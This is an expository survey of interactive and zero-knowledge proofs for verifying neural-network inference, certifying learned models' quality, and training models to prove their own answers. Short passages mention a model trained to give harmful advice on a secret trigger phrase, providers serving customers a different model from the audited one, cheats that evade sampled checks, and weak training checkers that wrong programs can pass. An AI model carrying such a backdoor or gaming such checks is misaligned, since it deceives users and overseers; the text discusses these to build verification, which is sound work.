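This is a sum over 0/1 values of j, so the sum-check protocol applies directly. With arithmetic modulo 101:

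1. Arthur draws q = 5 and r = 7 and computes Z(5, 7) = 98 from the product Merlin sent.
2. Merlin sends A(5, X)·B(X, 7) = 31 + 34X + 2X². Its values at 0 and 1 are 31 and 67, which add up to 98. Arthur draws 3 and gets 50.
3. Arthur knows the weights and computes A(5, 3) = 14. Merlin claims that B(3, 7) = 18, which passes because 14 · 18 = 50.

The claim about B then becomes a claim about the previous layer. If Merlin had written 51 instead of 50 in the product, Arthur would have started from 32, and Merlin would have had to defend a false sum.

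If each entry in a product is the sum of 2,000 terms, checking the product takes only 11 rounds. Merlin also does little extra work. Multiplying a 2,000 × 2,000 table of weights by a batch of 2,048 inputs takes about 8 billion multiplications, while the work of proving the result grows with the size of the tables, which have about 8 million entries in total.

Activations are harder because no low-degree polynomial can match the most common one, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged. A nonzero polynomial that is 0 at a million negative whole numbers has degree at least a million. Ghodsi and colleagues squared each number instead, which adds a sum-check of degree 3. They kept softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, only in the last layer, where the client can compute it himself.

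The protocol also needs whole numbers, so the trained weights and inputs were multiplied by constants and rounded. Larger constants preserve more detail but make the values computed later very large. On one digit-recognition task, scaling both by 16 gave values up to 1.3 × 10¹⁵, while scaling both by 64 gave values up to 5.6 × 10²¹, too large for the prime 2⁶¹ − 1.

The timing tests used a speech-recognition network with three hidden layers of 2,000 neurons, on batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs. Checking was 8 to 82 times faster for the client than running the network, and proving added about 5% to the server's time. The client and server exchanged less than 8 kilobytes, and the soundness error was below 2⁻³⁰. Another network, for handwritten digits, reached 99.4% accuracy, so the squared activations lowered accuracy only slightly on this task. The client must read all the weights once per batch,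 which is about as much work as running the network on one input, so it saves time only on batches.

### Rounding and lookup tables

Squaring without rounding roughly doubles the number of digits at every layer. This is manageable for three layers but infeasible for the 64 layers of a large language model, so the network has to round during the computation. Rounding, like ReLU, is not a low-degree polynomial.

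Merlin can supply the rounded value and let Arthur check it. To halve 7 and round down, Merlin sends q = 3 and a remainder s = 1, and Arthur checks that 7 = 2q + s. But modulo 101, q = 54 and s = 0 also pass, because 108 leaves the remainder 7. So Arthur must also check that q is at most 49 and that s is 0 or 1. The same problem arises at every step of a real network. Solberg uses a prime near 2³¹ because such small numbers are fast to compute with, but a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹. Much of his system consists of bounds that ensure equations modulo p also hold for ordinary whole numbers.

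Lookup tables handle both these range checks and the activations. Suppose a table lists ReLU's input-output pairs for −2 to 2, and a layer has the inputs −1, 2 and −1. Merlin writes down the pairs (−1, 0), (2, 2) and (−1, 0), together with how often he used each row of the table. Arthur then draws γ = 10 and X = 50, encodes each pair (a, b) as a + γb, and compares two sums of fractions modulo 101:

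- from the layer: 1/(X + 1) + 1/(X − 22) + 1/(X + 1) = 2 + 83 + 2 = 87;
- from the table: 2/(X + 1) + 1/(X − 22) = 4 + 83 = 87.

If Merlin had given 1 as the first output, the first sum would be 53. When the prime is large, a pair missing from the table almost always makes the sums differ. Real layers have too many pairs for Arthur to add up, so Merlin proves the sums with a version of the layered-circuit protocol.

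This method, called LogUp, can fail if there are too many lookups. A false pair used 101 times would contribute 101/(X − c), where c is its code. That is 0 modulo 101, so the check would miss it. A run of the language model Qwen2.5-32B on 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs about 720 billion lookups, far more than Solberg's prime of about 2.1 billion. He splits them into 726 groups, each smaller than the prime.

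Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, leave the awkward, non-polynomial steps out of the proof. They use a network with a polynomial backbone and treat the factors that come from those steps as public inputs. Merlin proves that the backbone's output is right for those factors, but not that the factors are right. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments do not verify language-model inference from end to end.

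### Floating-point arithmetic

Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result depends on the order of operations. With three digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in an order that can change with the software or with how many requests they handle together. A tiny difference can change one word of the answer, and then every word after it.

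Solberg therefore defines a new version of the model in whole numbers, with every rounding step specified, and the provider has to serve that version. The whole-number version chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection, compared with 95.5% for a common 8-bit floating-point version. The loss was smaller on benchmarks, where scores fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 88.6% to 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The proof is exact but covers only the whole-number model, so these comparisons are the only evidence of how closely that model matches the original.

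Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that providers don't want to run a whole-number version of their model. If they serve the ordinary model but prove the whole-number version's computation, the two will sometimes disagree, and an honest provider will be unable to produce a proof. Whether a proof appears would then also reveal something about the hidden computation. Song instead proposes leaving the model as it is and checking each operation separately, allowing for a certified amount of rounding error.

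### Secret weights

In SafetyNets the client knows the weights, but most commercial providers keep theirs secret. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, is meant for such providers. The provider can publish a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without listing them. At the end of the sum-check, Arthur needs the value of the weights' polynomial at one random point. Merlin sends the value with a proof that it matches the commitment. Relying on a commitment makes the protocol an argument, since a Merlin with unlimited computing power could break the commitment. The commitment also lets Arthur check that two answers came from the same weights.

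A commitment alone does not keep the weights secret, because each proof reveals some values computed from them. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs from his system would be enough to recover the weights, so he recommends it for models whose weights are public. Hiding the weights requires a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Commitments also help when public weights are too large for a client to store. The protocol in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) lets a client use Llama 2-70B, which has 70 billion weights, with 179 megabytes of local storage instead of 140 gigabytes.

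### What a proof costs in 2026

The largest model in Solberg's comparison is Llama 4 Maverick, which the AI company Anthropic used for its system FlashProve. The model has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for any one token. According to the page of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. Solberg gives these figures, each for a single GPU:

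| System | Weights | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | – |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB |

The systems prove different things. zkLLM and FlashProve hide the weights, but Sable does not. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after 1,024 given ones, while a Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of words and where the reply stops. The systems also ran on different GPUs, which explains part of Sable's lead over zkLLM. General-purpose tools are still far from this scale. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a time of 14 seconds on a laptop for a model with 250,000 weights, compared with 237 seconds for the older tool ezkl.

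Proving took Sable 41 to 50 times as long as running the whole-number model, and about 90 times as long as running a fast 8-bit version. At rental prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens cost 6.4 cents. For FlashProve, Song cites a proving time 71 to 93 times as long as an efficient server needs to read the prompt.

These ratios depend heavily on the workload. Solberg's test sequences were almost all prompt, with only 16 generated tokens, and a model processes prompt tokens much faster than it generates new ones. His server generates about 27 tokens per second for a single user, so a 2,048-token answer to an equally long prompt would take about 75 seconds, nearly as long as the proof. If the server handled 32 users at once, each answer would use only about five seconds of server time, and the proof would again take many times longer than that.

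Arthur needs 18.8 seconds on one processor core to check the 4,096-token proof, while a GPU computes the answer in 1.9 seconds. But he needs neither a GPU nor the weights. Solberg expects a verifier written entirely in compiled code to take a few seconds.

### Cheaper checks

If Arthur has the weights, the full prompt and the seed, he can check the output by running the model again. Methods such as TOPLOC make this easier by having the provider send a fingerprint of the network's intermediate values, which Arthur compares with his own, allowing for rounding error. A customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the seed, and knows only his part of the prompt.

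A client who uses two servers can act as referee between them. If they disagree about a computation of a billion steps, the client asks both for the state halfway through. If those states differ, the servers diverged in the first half, and otherwise in the second. Repeating this about 30 times narrows the disagreement to a single step, which the client can check directly. The method requires the computation to be exactly reproducible and at least one server to be honest. Replication in general also relies on servers failing independently, but Woodcock and colleagues point out that cloud servers often run the same hardware and software. Trusted hardware, which signs a statement about the program it is running, needs only one server, but the client must trust the chip's manufacturer.

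*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Merlin commits to every intermediate value but opens only a few. Arthur picks a random output neuron, recomputes its value from its inputs, then picks one of those inputs and continues back to the first layer. Checking unconnected neurons worked badly because errors tended to appear only in late layers. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but the guarantee covers only cases where Merlin used a substantially different model, not cases where he ran the right model and then tampered with the values. The team tried several attacks of this second kind on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B and detected them all, but this is only experimental evidence of soundness.

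Song's system also relies on samples. If at least half of the computation is wrong, the probability that 105 random checks all miss the errors is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A hash function chooses the samples, so a cheating provider can keep retrying in the hope of getting samples that miss the errors. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success is about 2⁻⁴¹.

With the default settings, however, a provider can skip just under half of the computation on every request and still pass. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song also leaves out some cheats designed to evade the checks. In one, the provider sets the prompt's internal values to zero above an early layer, which he estimates could save about 70% of the work on the prompt. Nobody has measured how much this would harm the answers.

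### What the proof leaves open

Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. An honest provider can give a valid proof that the model produced this answer, because the proof covers only whether the network was run correctly, not whether the answer is true. A commitment to the weights also doesn't show how the provider obtained them. If someone trained the model to give harmful advice whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, the provider can still validly prove that the model produced that advice.

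Anchuri and colleagues mention providers who show auditors an unbiased model and serve customers a biased one. Proofs can prevent this if auditors and customers both demand them for the same commitment. But the auditors still have to find out whether the committed model is biased, and the proofs won't reveal bias that their tests miss. Similarly, a provider could prove that it ran an explanation algorithm correctly even if the explanation named features that had no influence on the answer.

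## Can a learned model's quality be checked without learning it again?

A provider may prove that it trained and ran a model as promised, but the model may still be poor because the training data were skewed or the training got stuck. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, asked instead for a proof that a model is nearly as good as the best of its kind, however the provider found it. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, gives the example of a seller who offers a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can check that figure on his own data, but he cannot tell from this whether a more careful seller would have reached 95%.

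### An easy half and a hard half

Suppose examples (x, y) come from an unknown distribution, where x is an input and y is its correct label, 0 or 1. The error L(h) of a model h is the probability that h(x) differs from y. H is a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain size, and L(H) is the lowest error any model in H can achieve. Merlin claims that L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

Arthur can estimate L(h) by counting mistakes on random examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,600 examples are enough to estimate the error to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of how many parameters the model has. If he knows that some model in H makes no mistakes, he needs no other test to check h's quality.

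Usually he does not know that, and L(H) depends on every model in the class. The standard way for him to estimate L(H) is to learn a good model himself, which takes on the order of d/ε² examples. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in all 2ᵈ possible ways.

In PAC verification (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), Arthur and Merlin each draw their own examples and exchange messages. Arthur then either rejects or outputs a model h. For a slack factor α ≥ 1 and an error probability δ, the protocol must meet two conditions for every distribution it covers:

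- Completeness: with the honest Merlin, Pr[Arthur outputs an h with L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ.
- Soundness: with any Merlin, Pr[Arthur outputs an h with L(h) > α·L(H) + ε] ≤ δ.

As in the protocols for delegating computations, the honest Merlin must run in polynomial time. Arthur has less access to the data than in an interactive proof of proximity, because he can't choose which part to look at. But Merlin doesn't see Arthur's examples, so Arthur can use them as he would private coins.

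### Proving that no cut-off does much better

Take rules of the form "a patient is ill if a certain blood marker is at least t". Merlin proposes t = 0.5, which is wrong for 20% of patients. To show that no other cut-off is much better, he claims that

- 10% of all patients are ill and have a marker below 0.5;
- 10% of all patients are healthy and have a marker of at least 0.5.

A cut-off of 0.5 or more misses everyone in the first group, and a cut-off of 0.5 or less raises a false alarm for everyone in the second. So every cut-off is wrong for at least 10% of patients, and Arthur can check the percentage of patients in each group on a random sample. He still can't conclude that 20% is the lowest possible error. If the ill patients in the first group all had markers between 0.4 and 0.5, and no healthy patient did, a cut-off of 0.4 would halve the error. Goldwasser and colleagues show that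 Merlin can always certify at least half of the lowest error, so the protocol works with α = 2.

With a single cut-off, Merlin's help saves Arthur no examples, since Arthur could find a good cut-off himself with about as many. Suppose instead that d hospitals each use their own cut-off. This class has VC dimension d, and Merlin's certificate lists two groups of patients for each hospital, with their percentages. Arthur has to check all 2d percentages without drawing enough patients to estimate each one.

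Arthur can check Merlin's claim about how common each group is by counting the pairs of patients in a sample who belong to the same group. Suppose Merlin claims that 10,000 groups are equally common, but half of them are empty and the others are twice as common as claimed. In a sample of 1,000 patients, Arthur expects about 50 such pairs if the claim is true and about 100 if it is false. He can tell these cases apart even though his sample includes no patients from most of the groups. Such tests, called identity tests, compare a sample with any stated distribution over k outcomes, and the number of examples they need grows only like √k.

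*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) removed the factor of two for a related class, in which a model labels points 1 inside d intervals of a line and 0 elsewhere. Merlin cuts the line into d/ε cells of equal probability and sends a summary of the data that treats each cell as a single point. Arthur checks the summary with an identity test and computes the best model from it himself. The summary loses little accuracy because d intervals have only 2d ends, so at most 2d cells contain an end, and together these cells hold at most a fraction 2ε of the data.

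Both protocols work for any distribution of the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they need these numbers of examples:

| | Formula | d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning without help | d/ε² | 1 million |
| Arthur, Goldwasser and colleagues | √d/ε⁶ | 100 million |
| Merlin, Goldwasser and colleagues | d³/ε⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Arthur, Mutreja and Shafer | √d/ε^2.5 | 32,000 |
| Merlin, Mutreja and Shafer | d²/ε⁴ | 10¹² |

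At ε = 0.1, the older protocol saves Arthur examples only if d exceeds about 100 million, although Goldwasser and colleagues believed that ε⁶ could be improved to ε². The newer protocol cuts the number he needs by a factor of about 30 in this case, but the honest Merlin needs a million times as many examples as he would just to learn the model. He needs this many because the identity test may reject a summary that is only roughly right, so he has to know the percentages very precisely.

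### Where Merlin cannot help

Mutreja and Shafer also proved that Arthur needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples for every class of VC dimension d, if the protocol has to work for all distributions. The proof uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and compares two situations. In one, every label is a fair coin toss, so every model is wrong half the time. In the other, each input has a preferred label that comes up slightly more often, so the best model has an error of 1/2 − ε. A cheating Merlin can behave in the second situation exactly as the honest Merlin would in the first, so Arthur has to tell them apart using his own examples. Until some input comes up twice, the labels look like fair coin tosses in both situations, and with d inputs it takes about √d examples before one repeats.

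For some classes of models, Merlin's help barely reduces the number of examples Arthur needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class with VC dimension of order d log d for which Arthur still needs on the order of d examples. There are 2d² possible inputs, and each model in the class gives the label 1 to exactly half of them. The correct label is always 1, but only inputs from one particular half occur. One model labels this half perfectly, while every other model in the class is wrong at least a quarter of the time. Merlin can pretend that all inputs are equally common. Every model would then be wrong half the time, and Arthur would have no reason to reject the one Merlin proposes. Arthur can detect the lie only through repeated inputs, which takes about d examples.

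This bound depends on a rule that Arthur may output only models from the class. Without the rule, Merlin could propose "always 1", and Arthur could confirm it with a few examples. The restriction makes sense if the buyer needs a particular kind of model, such as one that fits on a small device.

### Hiding known answers among the questions

Merlin may also have a better kind of access to the data. Suppose an unknown function f labels inputs of n bits, and Merlin can query f at any input, while Arthur sees f only at random inputs. For any set T of bit positions, the parity of T is 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd, and 0 otherwise. The Fourier coefficient of f at T measures how well f matches this parity. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree on half of inputs, and 0.5 if they agree on 75% of inputs.

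These coefficients determine f completely. If only a few of them differ from 0, Arthur can learn f by estimating those few from random examples, but he must first find them among 2ⁿ possibilities. It is widely assumed that no algorithm can do this efficiently from random examples, an assumption called learning parity with noise. With queries, an algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin finds them in polynomial time.

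If Merlin sent a list of the large coefficients, Arthur could rule out extra entries by finding that they are close to 0, but he would not notice a missing one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore have Arthur run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm himself and ask Merlin for the values of f. He chooses the questions so that he already knows some of the answers.

Take n = 4, and suppose that Arthur has the random example f(1011) = 0. He secretly picks a position, say the second, flips that bit and sends Merlin 1111. Merlin has to return the value of f at each of the four inputs that differ from 1111 in one bit:

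| Input | 0111 | 1011 | 1101 | 1110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Arthur already knows the value at 1011, but Merlin cannot tell which of the four values Arthur will check. Arthur can also use the answers to find the parity. If f is the parity of the bits at some set of positions T, flipping a bit changes the value exactly when its position is in T. Arthur doesn't know f(1111), so he tries both possibilities. If f(1111) is 0, the first and third flips change the value, so T = {1, 3}.

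When f only roughly matches a parity, some of these values are misleading, so Arthur needs many starting points and takes a majority vote for each position. He generates these starting points by adding up several disguised examples in all possible combinations. If Merlin lies often enough to change the outcome of the votes for some position, Arthur has a small chance of catching him in each run. More runs raise that chance, and all of them fit into two messages. To find every parity of 100 bits that has a coefficient of at least 0.5 in absolute value, with a 1% chance of error, Arthur needs about 85,000 random examples and Merlin makes at most 35 billion queries.

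The proof assumes that every input is equally likely and that f determines each label without noise. It applies to many familiar classes, including decision trees. Arthur's final model may have more nonzero coefficients than the best model in the class, so it may lie outside the class.

A simpler protocol uses the same trick when labels are hard to get but inputs are plentiful. Arthur sends Merlin a million unlabelled photos and mixes in 500 that he has labelled himself. If Merlin gets 1% of the labels wrong, Arthur catches him with probability above 99%. If Arthur finds no errors, he trains on Merlin's labels. Having 1% of the labels wrong adds at most about two percentage points to the error of the model that fits them best. The number of labels Arthur needs does not depend on the VC dimension, but he has to do the training himself.

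### Fewer examples and larger classes

In the parity protocol, Arthur needs more examples as the number of input bits grows. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, removed this dependence by estimating the sizes of the t largest coefficients without identifying their parities. Arthur can compare these sizes with those of the coefficients on Merlin's list to detect whether Merlin left any out. He needs only a constant number of random examples, regardless of input length, to find a parity whose coefficient is within a fixed small error of the largest.

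They also gave protocols for two more classes, again for uniformly random inputs:

- For functions that depend on only k of the n bits, Arthur needs on the order of 2ᵏ examples. For k = 10 this is about a thousand, times a constant.
- For circuits of constant depth with "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or" gates, he needs a number of examples that grows somewhat faster than any polynomial. Without Merlin, learning these circuits from random examples is a long-standing open problem, even when one of them fits the data perfectly.

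The guarantee for circuits is weak, because Arthur's error may be as large as the best possible error times a power of log n, where n is the number of input bits. If that power were (log₂ n)², then for 1,000-bit inputs and a best possible error of 0.1%, Arthur's error could be about 10%.

Gur and colleagues also show that if the honest Merlin may have unlimited computing power, verification needs only a constant number of labelled examples, for every class and every distribution of inputs. This is consistent with Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound because the hard cases for that bound have random labels, whereas here a fixed function determines every label.

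### When the data are quantum states

Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*, studied an Arthur who receives copies of an unknown quantum state but has too little quantum memory to measure several copies together. A few joint measurements, each on two copies, are enough to tell a pure state from a completely random mixture, but an Arthur who measures one copy at a time needs on the order of a million copies for a 40-qubit system.

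Caro and colleagues prove that for most problems of this kind, no Merlin can help Arthur by sending classical messages. The cheating Merlin in Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound illustrates why. Arthur knows what the honest Merlin would say if the state were the random mixture, so he can simulate Merlin himself on a classical computer. He then accepts the random mixture by completeness and rejects pure states by soundness, because a Merlin who behaved this way when the state was pure would be cheating. If the protocol worked, Arthur could therefore solve the problem alone with the same number of copies. The proof requires no assumption about how the unknown states are distributed.

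The result does not apply if Arthur and Merlin can exchange quantum states. For this case, Caro and colleagues construct protocols that let Arthur use fewer copies of the state than he would need alone, for example when he wants a complete description of it.

### Certifying an algorithm instead of a class

Few practical training methods guarantee a result near the best in its class, so Mutreja and Shafer proposed checking a weaker claim, that the model is at most ε worse than what a particular algorithm would produce on average. They gave protocols for algorithms that use the data only through statistical queries, such as "what fraction of patients over 60 are ill?", and need each answer only to within a tolerance τ. Arthur needs fewer examples than he would to run the algorithm himself if the queries in each batch divide the population into few enough groups.

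*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) removes this restriction and the need for the buyer and seller to exchange messages. The seller runs the algorithm and publishes the model with the answers to all k queries. A buyer replays the algorithm using these answers and checks all of the answers against one sample of his own.

The buyer needs much less data than the seller because the published answers fix all the queries before he draws his sample. An algorithm that chooses each query after seeing the previous answers can overfit if it reuses its data. To answer k such queries to within τ, the best known methods of preventing this need on the order of √k/τ² examples, or around ten million for a million queries and τ = 0.01. If the queries are fixed in advance, about 96,000 examples are enough to check all million answers to within 0.01, with at most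 a 1% chance that any estimate is off by more, by Hoeffding's inequality. The certificate takes less than a megabyte.

The seller and the buyer may have different data. A hospital buying a model rejects the certificate if its patients differ from the seller's in a way that noticeably changes the answers. If the hospital accepts, the model is valid for its own patients, whatever data the seller used. Soundness therefore needs no assumption about the distribution, but an honest seller can count on acceptance only if the two distributions match.

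For algorithms that make no random choices, the certificates are sound against any seller. For randomised algorithms, Ngo and Kim use a hash function to make the random choices and treat it as a perfectly random function. These certificates are therefore arguments, meaning they are sound only against sellers with limited computing power. They also work only if the algorithm draws its random numbers in a constant number of stages.

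Arthur's computing time remains a problem, because he has to replay the algorithm. Ngo and Kim show that this is partly unavoidable. If a protocol of their type verifies that a model is near the best in a class of VC dimension d, Arthur has to make at least 2^(c√d) statistical queries for some constant c > 0. The number of examples he needs grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, so with fewer queries he would need fewer examples than Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound allows.

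### Testing only the differences that matter

An identity test over all combinations of n bits needs about 2^(n/2) examples, which is around 10¹⁵ for n = 100. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) made such tests feasible by ignoring differences that no rule in a chosen class can detect. For instance, a researcher may want to know whether some small decision tree picks out a group over-represented among patients with a disease. On the order of d/ε² examples are enough to check a stated distribution against all rules in a class of VC dimension d, and far fewer are enough for some classes and distributions.

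These tests lead to verification protocols because "model h gets this example wrong" is itself a rule. If Merlin's description of the data passes the test for all such rules, it gives roughly the right error for every model in the class, so Arthur can use it to look for the best model. Bun and colleagues obtain a protocol that works for any data distribution when the models assign the label 1 inside k separate boxes in several dimensions.

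They also prove a lower bound for protocols that may assume a particular distribution of inputs, such as the uniform one, but must not accept a bad model when the assumption is false. The bound depends on the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on m random inputs. If the fit is still noticeably better than chance, Arthur needs at least on the order of √m examples. Assuming a convenient distribution therefore doesn't let him verify a rich class with few examples, unless he is willing to trust the assumption.

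### How far this is from neural networks

The protocols for parities and circuits assume uniformly random bits, which photos and text do not resemble. The protocols that work for any distribution cover intervals and boxes, and nobody has extended them to neural networks of a useful size. A typical network's VC dimension is at least on the order of its number of weights. For a billion weights and ε = 0.01, Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound is therefore around 300 million labelled examples, up to a constant factor. Real data may be easier than the worst case, but a protocol that exploits this needs an explicit assumption about what makes the data easier, and Arthur has to be able to check that assumption.

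Ngo and Kim's certificates come closer, because gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can be written as a series of statistical queries. Each step asks for the average gradient, which has one entry per weight. With a billion weights and 100,000 steps, that makes 10¹⁴ queries. A sample of 190,000 examples would be enough for Arthur to check them all at a tolerance of τ = 0.01, but the certificate would take up about 80 terabytes, and he would have to repeat every training step. A large network's gradient entries are also often far smaller than 0.01, and for τ = 10⁻⁶ he would need about 2 × 10¹³ examples. Even then, he would know only that the model is a legitimate result of this training method on his data.

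For now, a buyer can do the easy half, measuring accuracy, for any network whose answers he can mark as right or wrong. That is enough if he only needs, say, 80% accuracy. If a seller claims to have nearly the best model of its kind, the buyer can refute the claim by testing that model against a clearly better one of the same kind from a rival. If no rival offers one, he still doesn't know whether a better model exists.

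## Can a model be trained to prove that its answers are right?

A model with 98% accuracy is wrong on one question in fifty, and a user can't tell which one from the accuracy figure. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) therefore train the model to play Merlin. It gives an answer and then has to convince Arthur that this particular answer is right. How much a user can trust Arthur's acceptance depends on whether Arthur is a hand-written program, a second network that learns to check, or a person.

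### A verifier written by hand

Suppose a user asks a model for the greatest common divisor (GCD) of 212 and 159, which is the largest number that divides both. The model answers 53 and adds the numbers 1 and −1 as its proof. Arthur checks that 53 divides 212 and 159, and that 1 · 212 + (−1) · 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 53.

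A wrong answer fails at least one of the two tests. For example, 1 divides both inputs, but every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no proof can produce a sum of 1. The number 106 equals 2 · 212 − 2 · 159 but does not divide 159. Arthur tosses no coins and asks no questions here, so this is an ordinary written proof with a soundness error of zero. The general definition also covers protocols with many rounds and a small error s.

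Amit and colleagues separate two guarantees that accuracy figures tend to blur:

- Soundness is a property of Arthur, and here it holds in the worst case, with error at most s.
- Verifiability is a property of the model. It is the probability that the model gives an answer and convinces Arthur of it, when the inputs come from a stated distribution.

A model with verifiability β is right with probability at least β − s. Training the neural network that plays Merlin changes only β, because Arthur stays fixed. A model that is badly trained or given unfamiliar inputs will convince Arthur less often, but his soundness guarantee holds in the worst case, so he still accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s.

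### Imitation and reinforcement

Networks learn by making small changes to their weights in whatever direction improves a score. Arthur is a program that outputs only yes or no, so we can't differentiate its verdict to find that direction. Amit and colleagues give two training methods that avoid this problem.

In transcript learning, the trainer collects conversations that Arthur accepted and teaches the model to reproduce them token by token. This raises the probability that the model's messages match the recorded ones exactly. That probability is a lower bound on the model's verifiability, because Arthur may accept other messages too. The numbers −2 and 3 also prove that 53 is the GCD, since −2 · 212 + 3 · 159 = 53, but the model gets no credit for them if the transcript contains 1 and −1.

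The transcripts can come from an honest prover if there is one that runs in polynomial time, as in doubly efficient proofs. Otherwise the trainer can sometimes start from the proof and build the problem around it. For example, the factors of p − 1 are hard to find for a given large prime p, so the trainer can choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. The model may then learn patterns specific to problems built this way and do worse on problems that arise in other ways.

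The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no transcripts. The model writes its own answers and proofs, and the trainer runs Arthur on them. The trainer then updates the model to make each accepted conversation a little more likely, and makes no update for rejected ones. On average, these updates point exactly in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. But a model that convinces Arthur once in a million attempts would learn almost nothing, so the trainer has to begin with transcript learning or some other source of early successes.

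Transcript learning also has a convergence theorem. The number of transcripts it requires grows with the square of the proof's length. The theorem assumes that the probability of matching the transcripts is a concave function of the model's weights (roughly, that it has a single peak), which is not true of neural networks in general.

### What happened with greatest common divisors

The experiment used a small language model with 6.3 million weights and pairs of numbers up to 10,000. On 1,000 new pairs, the results were:

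| Training | Right answers | Answers proved to Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then reinforcement | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

In the last row, the model wrote out some steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding a GCD, before writing the proof. Arthur never saw these steps. Adding them improved the results with far less training time than reinforcement learning did, about 75 minutes per run instead of over a month. The models also proved more answers than they could have by carrying out only as many steps as they were shown in training.

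Arthur rejects every wrong GCD, but he also rejects some correct ones, so a rejection is a useful warning only when the model is good at proving its correct answers. After plain transcript learning, he rejects 39.7% of answers although only 1.2% of all answers are wrong, which means about 97% of the rejected answers are right. With intermediate steps, he rejects 4% of answers, and about a third of those are wrong.

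A GCD is easy to compute, so the experiment tests the training methods rather than putting them to practical use. Each task also needed its own model. More seriously, somebody has to write a sound verifier for each task, and nobody knows how to do that for most questions people ask language models.

Amit and colleagues count reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train large language models, as an implementation of their second method. But the checkers used in this training are often much weaker than theirs. Some compare the final answer with a stored solution, which a user with a new question doesn't have. Others run the model's program on a set of tests, which an incorrect program may pass. Training with these checkers can improve the model's average accuracy, but it gives the user no worst-case guarantee for a single answer.

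### Letting Arthur learn, and why he should move first

If nobody can program Arthur by hand, researchers can try to train it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains two networks in a game of yes-or-no questions. Training rewards Arthur for correct answers and Merlin whenever Arthur says yes, even if the right answer is no. Merlin therefore helps Arthur when the right answer is yes and tries to mislead it when the right answer is no, which mirrors completeness and soundness.

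Whether this produces a real proof protocol depends on who fixes his strategy first. A strategy here means a network's weights, the rule by which it will treat all inputs, and not a single message. Anil and colleagues went through all eight orders in which the two players can choose their strategies and the input can become known, looking in each case at the equilibria, the outcomes from which no player wants to depart:

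| Order | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Arthur chooses before he knows the input, and Merlin chooses after Arthur (2 orders) | exactly the complete and sound protocols |
| Both choose at once, then the input appears | complete and sound protocols, but also useless ones |
| Merlin chooses, then Arthur, then the input appears | Merlin reveals nothing |
| The input appears before Arthur chooses (4 orders) | Arthur always gives the one right answer and checks nothing |

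When Merlin goes first, he does better by sending noise than by sending useful messages. Suppose that half of all inputs have the answer yes. Merlin's loss on each input is −ln q, where q is the probability Arthur assigns to yes. If Merlin's messages carry no information, Arthur can do no better than q = 0.5, and Merlin's loss is 0.69. If the messages revealed the correct answer, Arthur would learn to read them. With q at 99% when the answer is yes and 1% when it is no, Merlin's average loss would be about 2.3.

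When Arthur goes first, he has to choose a rule that still works after Merlin has found the best messages against it. The definition of soundness follows the same order, since it fixes one verifier and then considers every possible prover. When both choose at the same time, a sound protocol is stable, but so is an outcome where Merlin sends noise and Arthur ignores him, because neither gains by changing alone.

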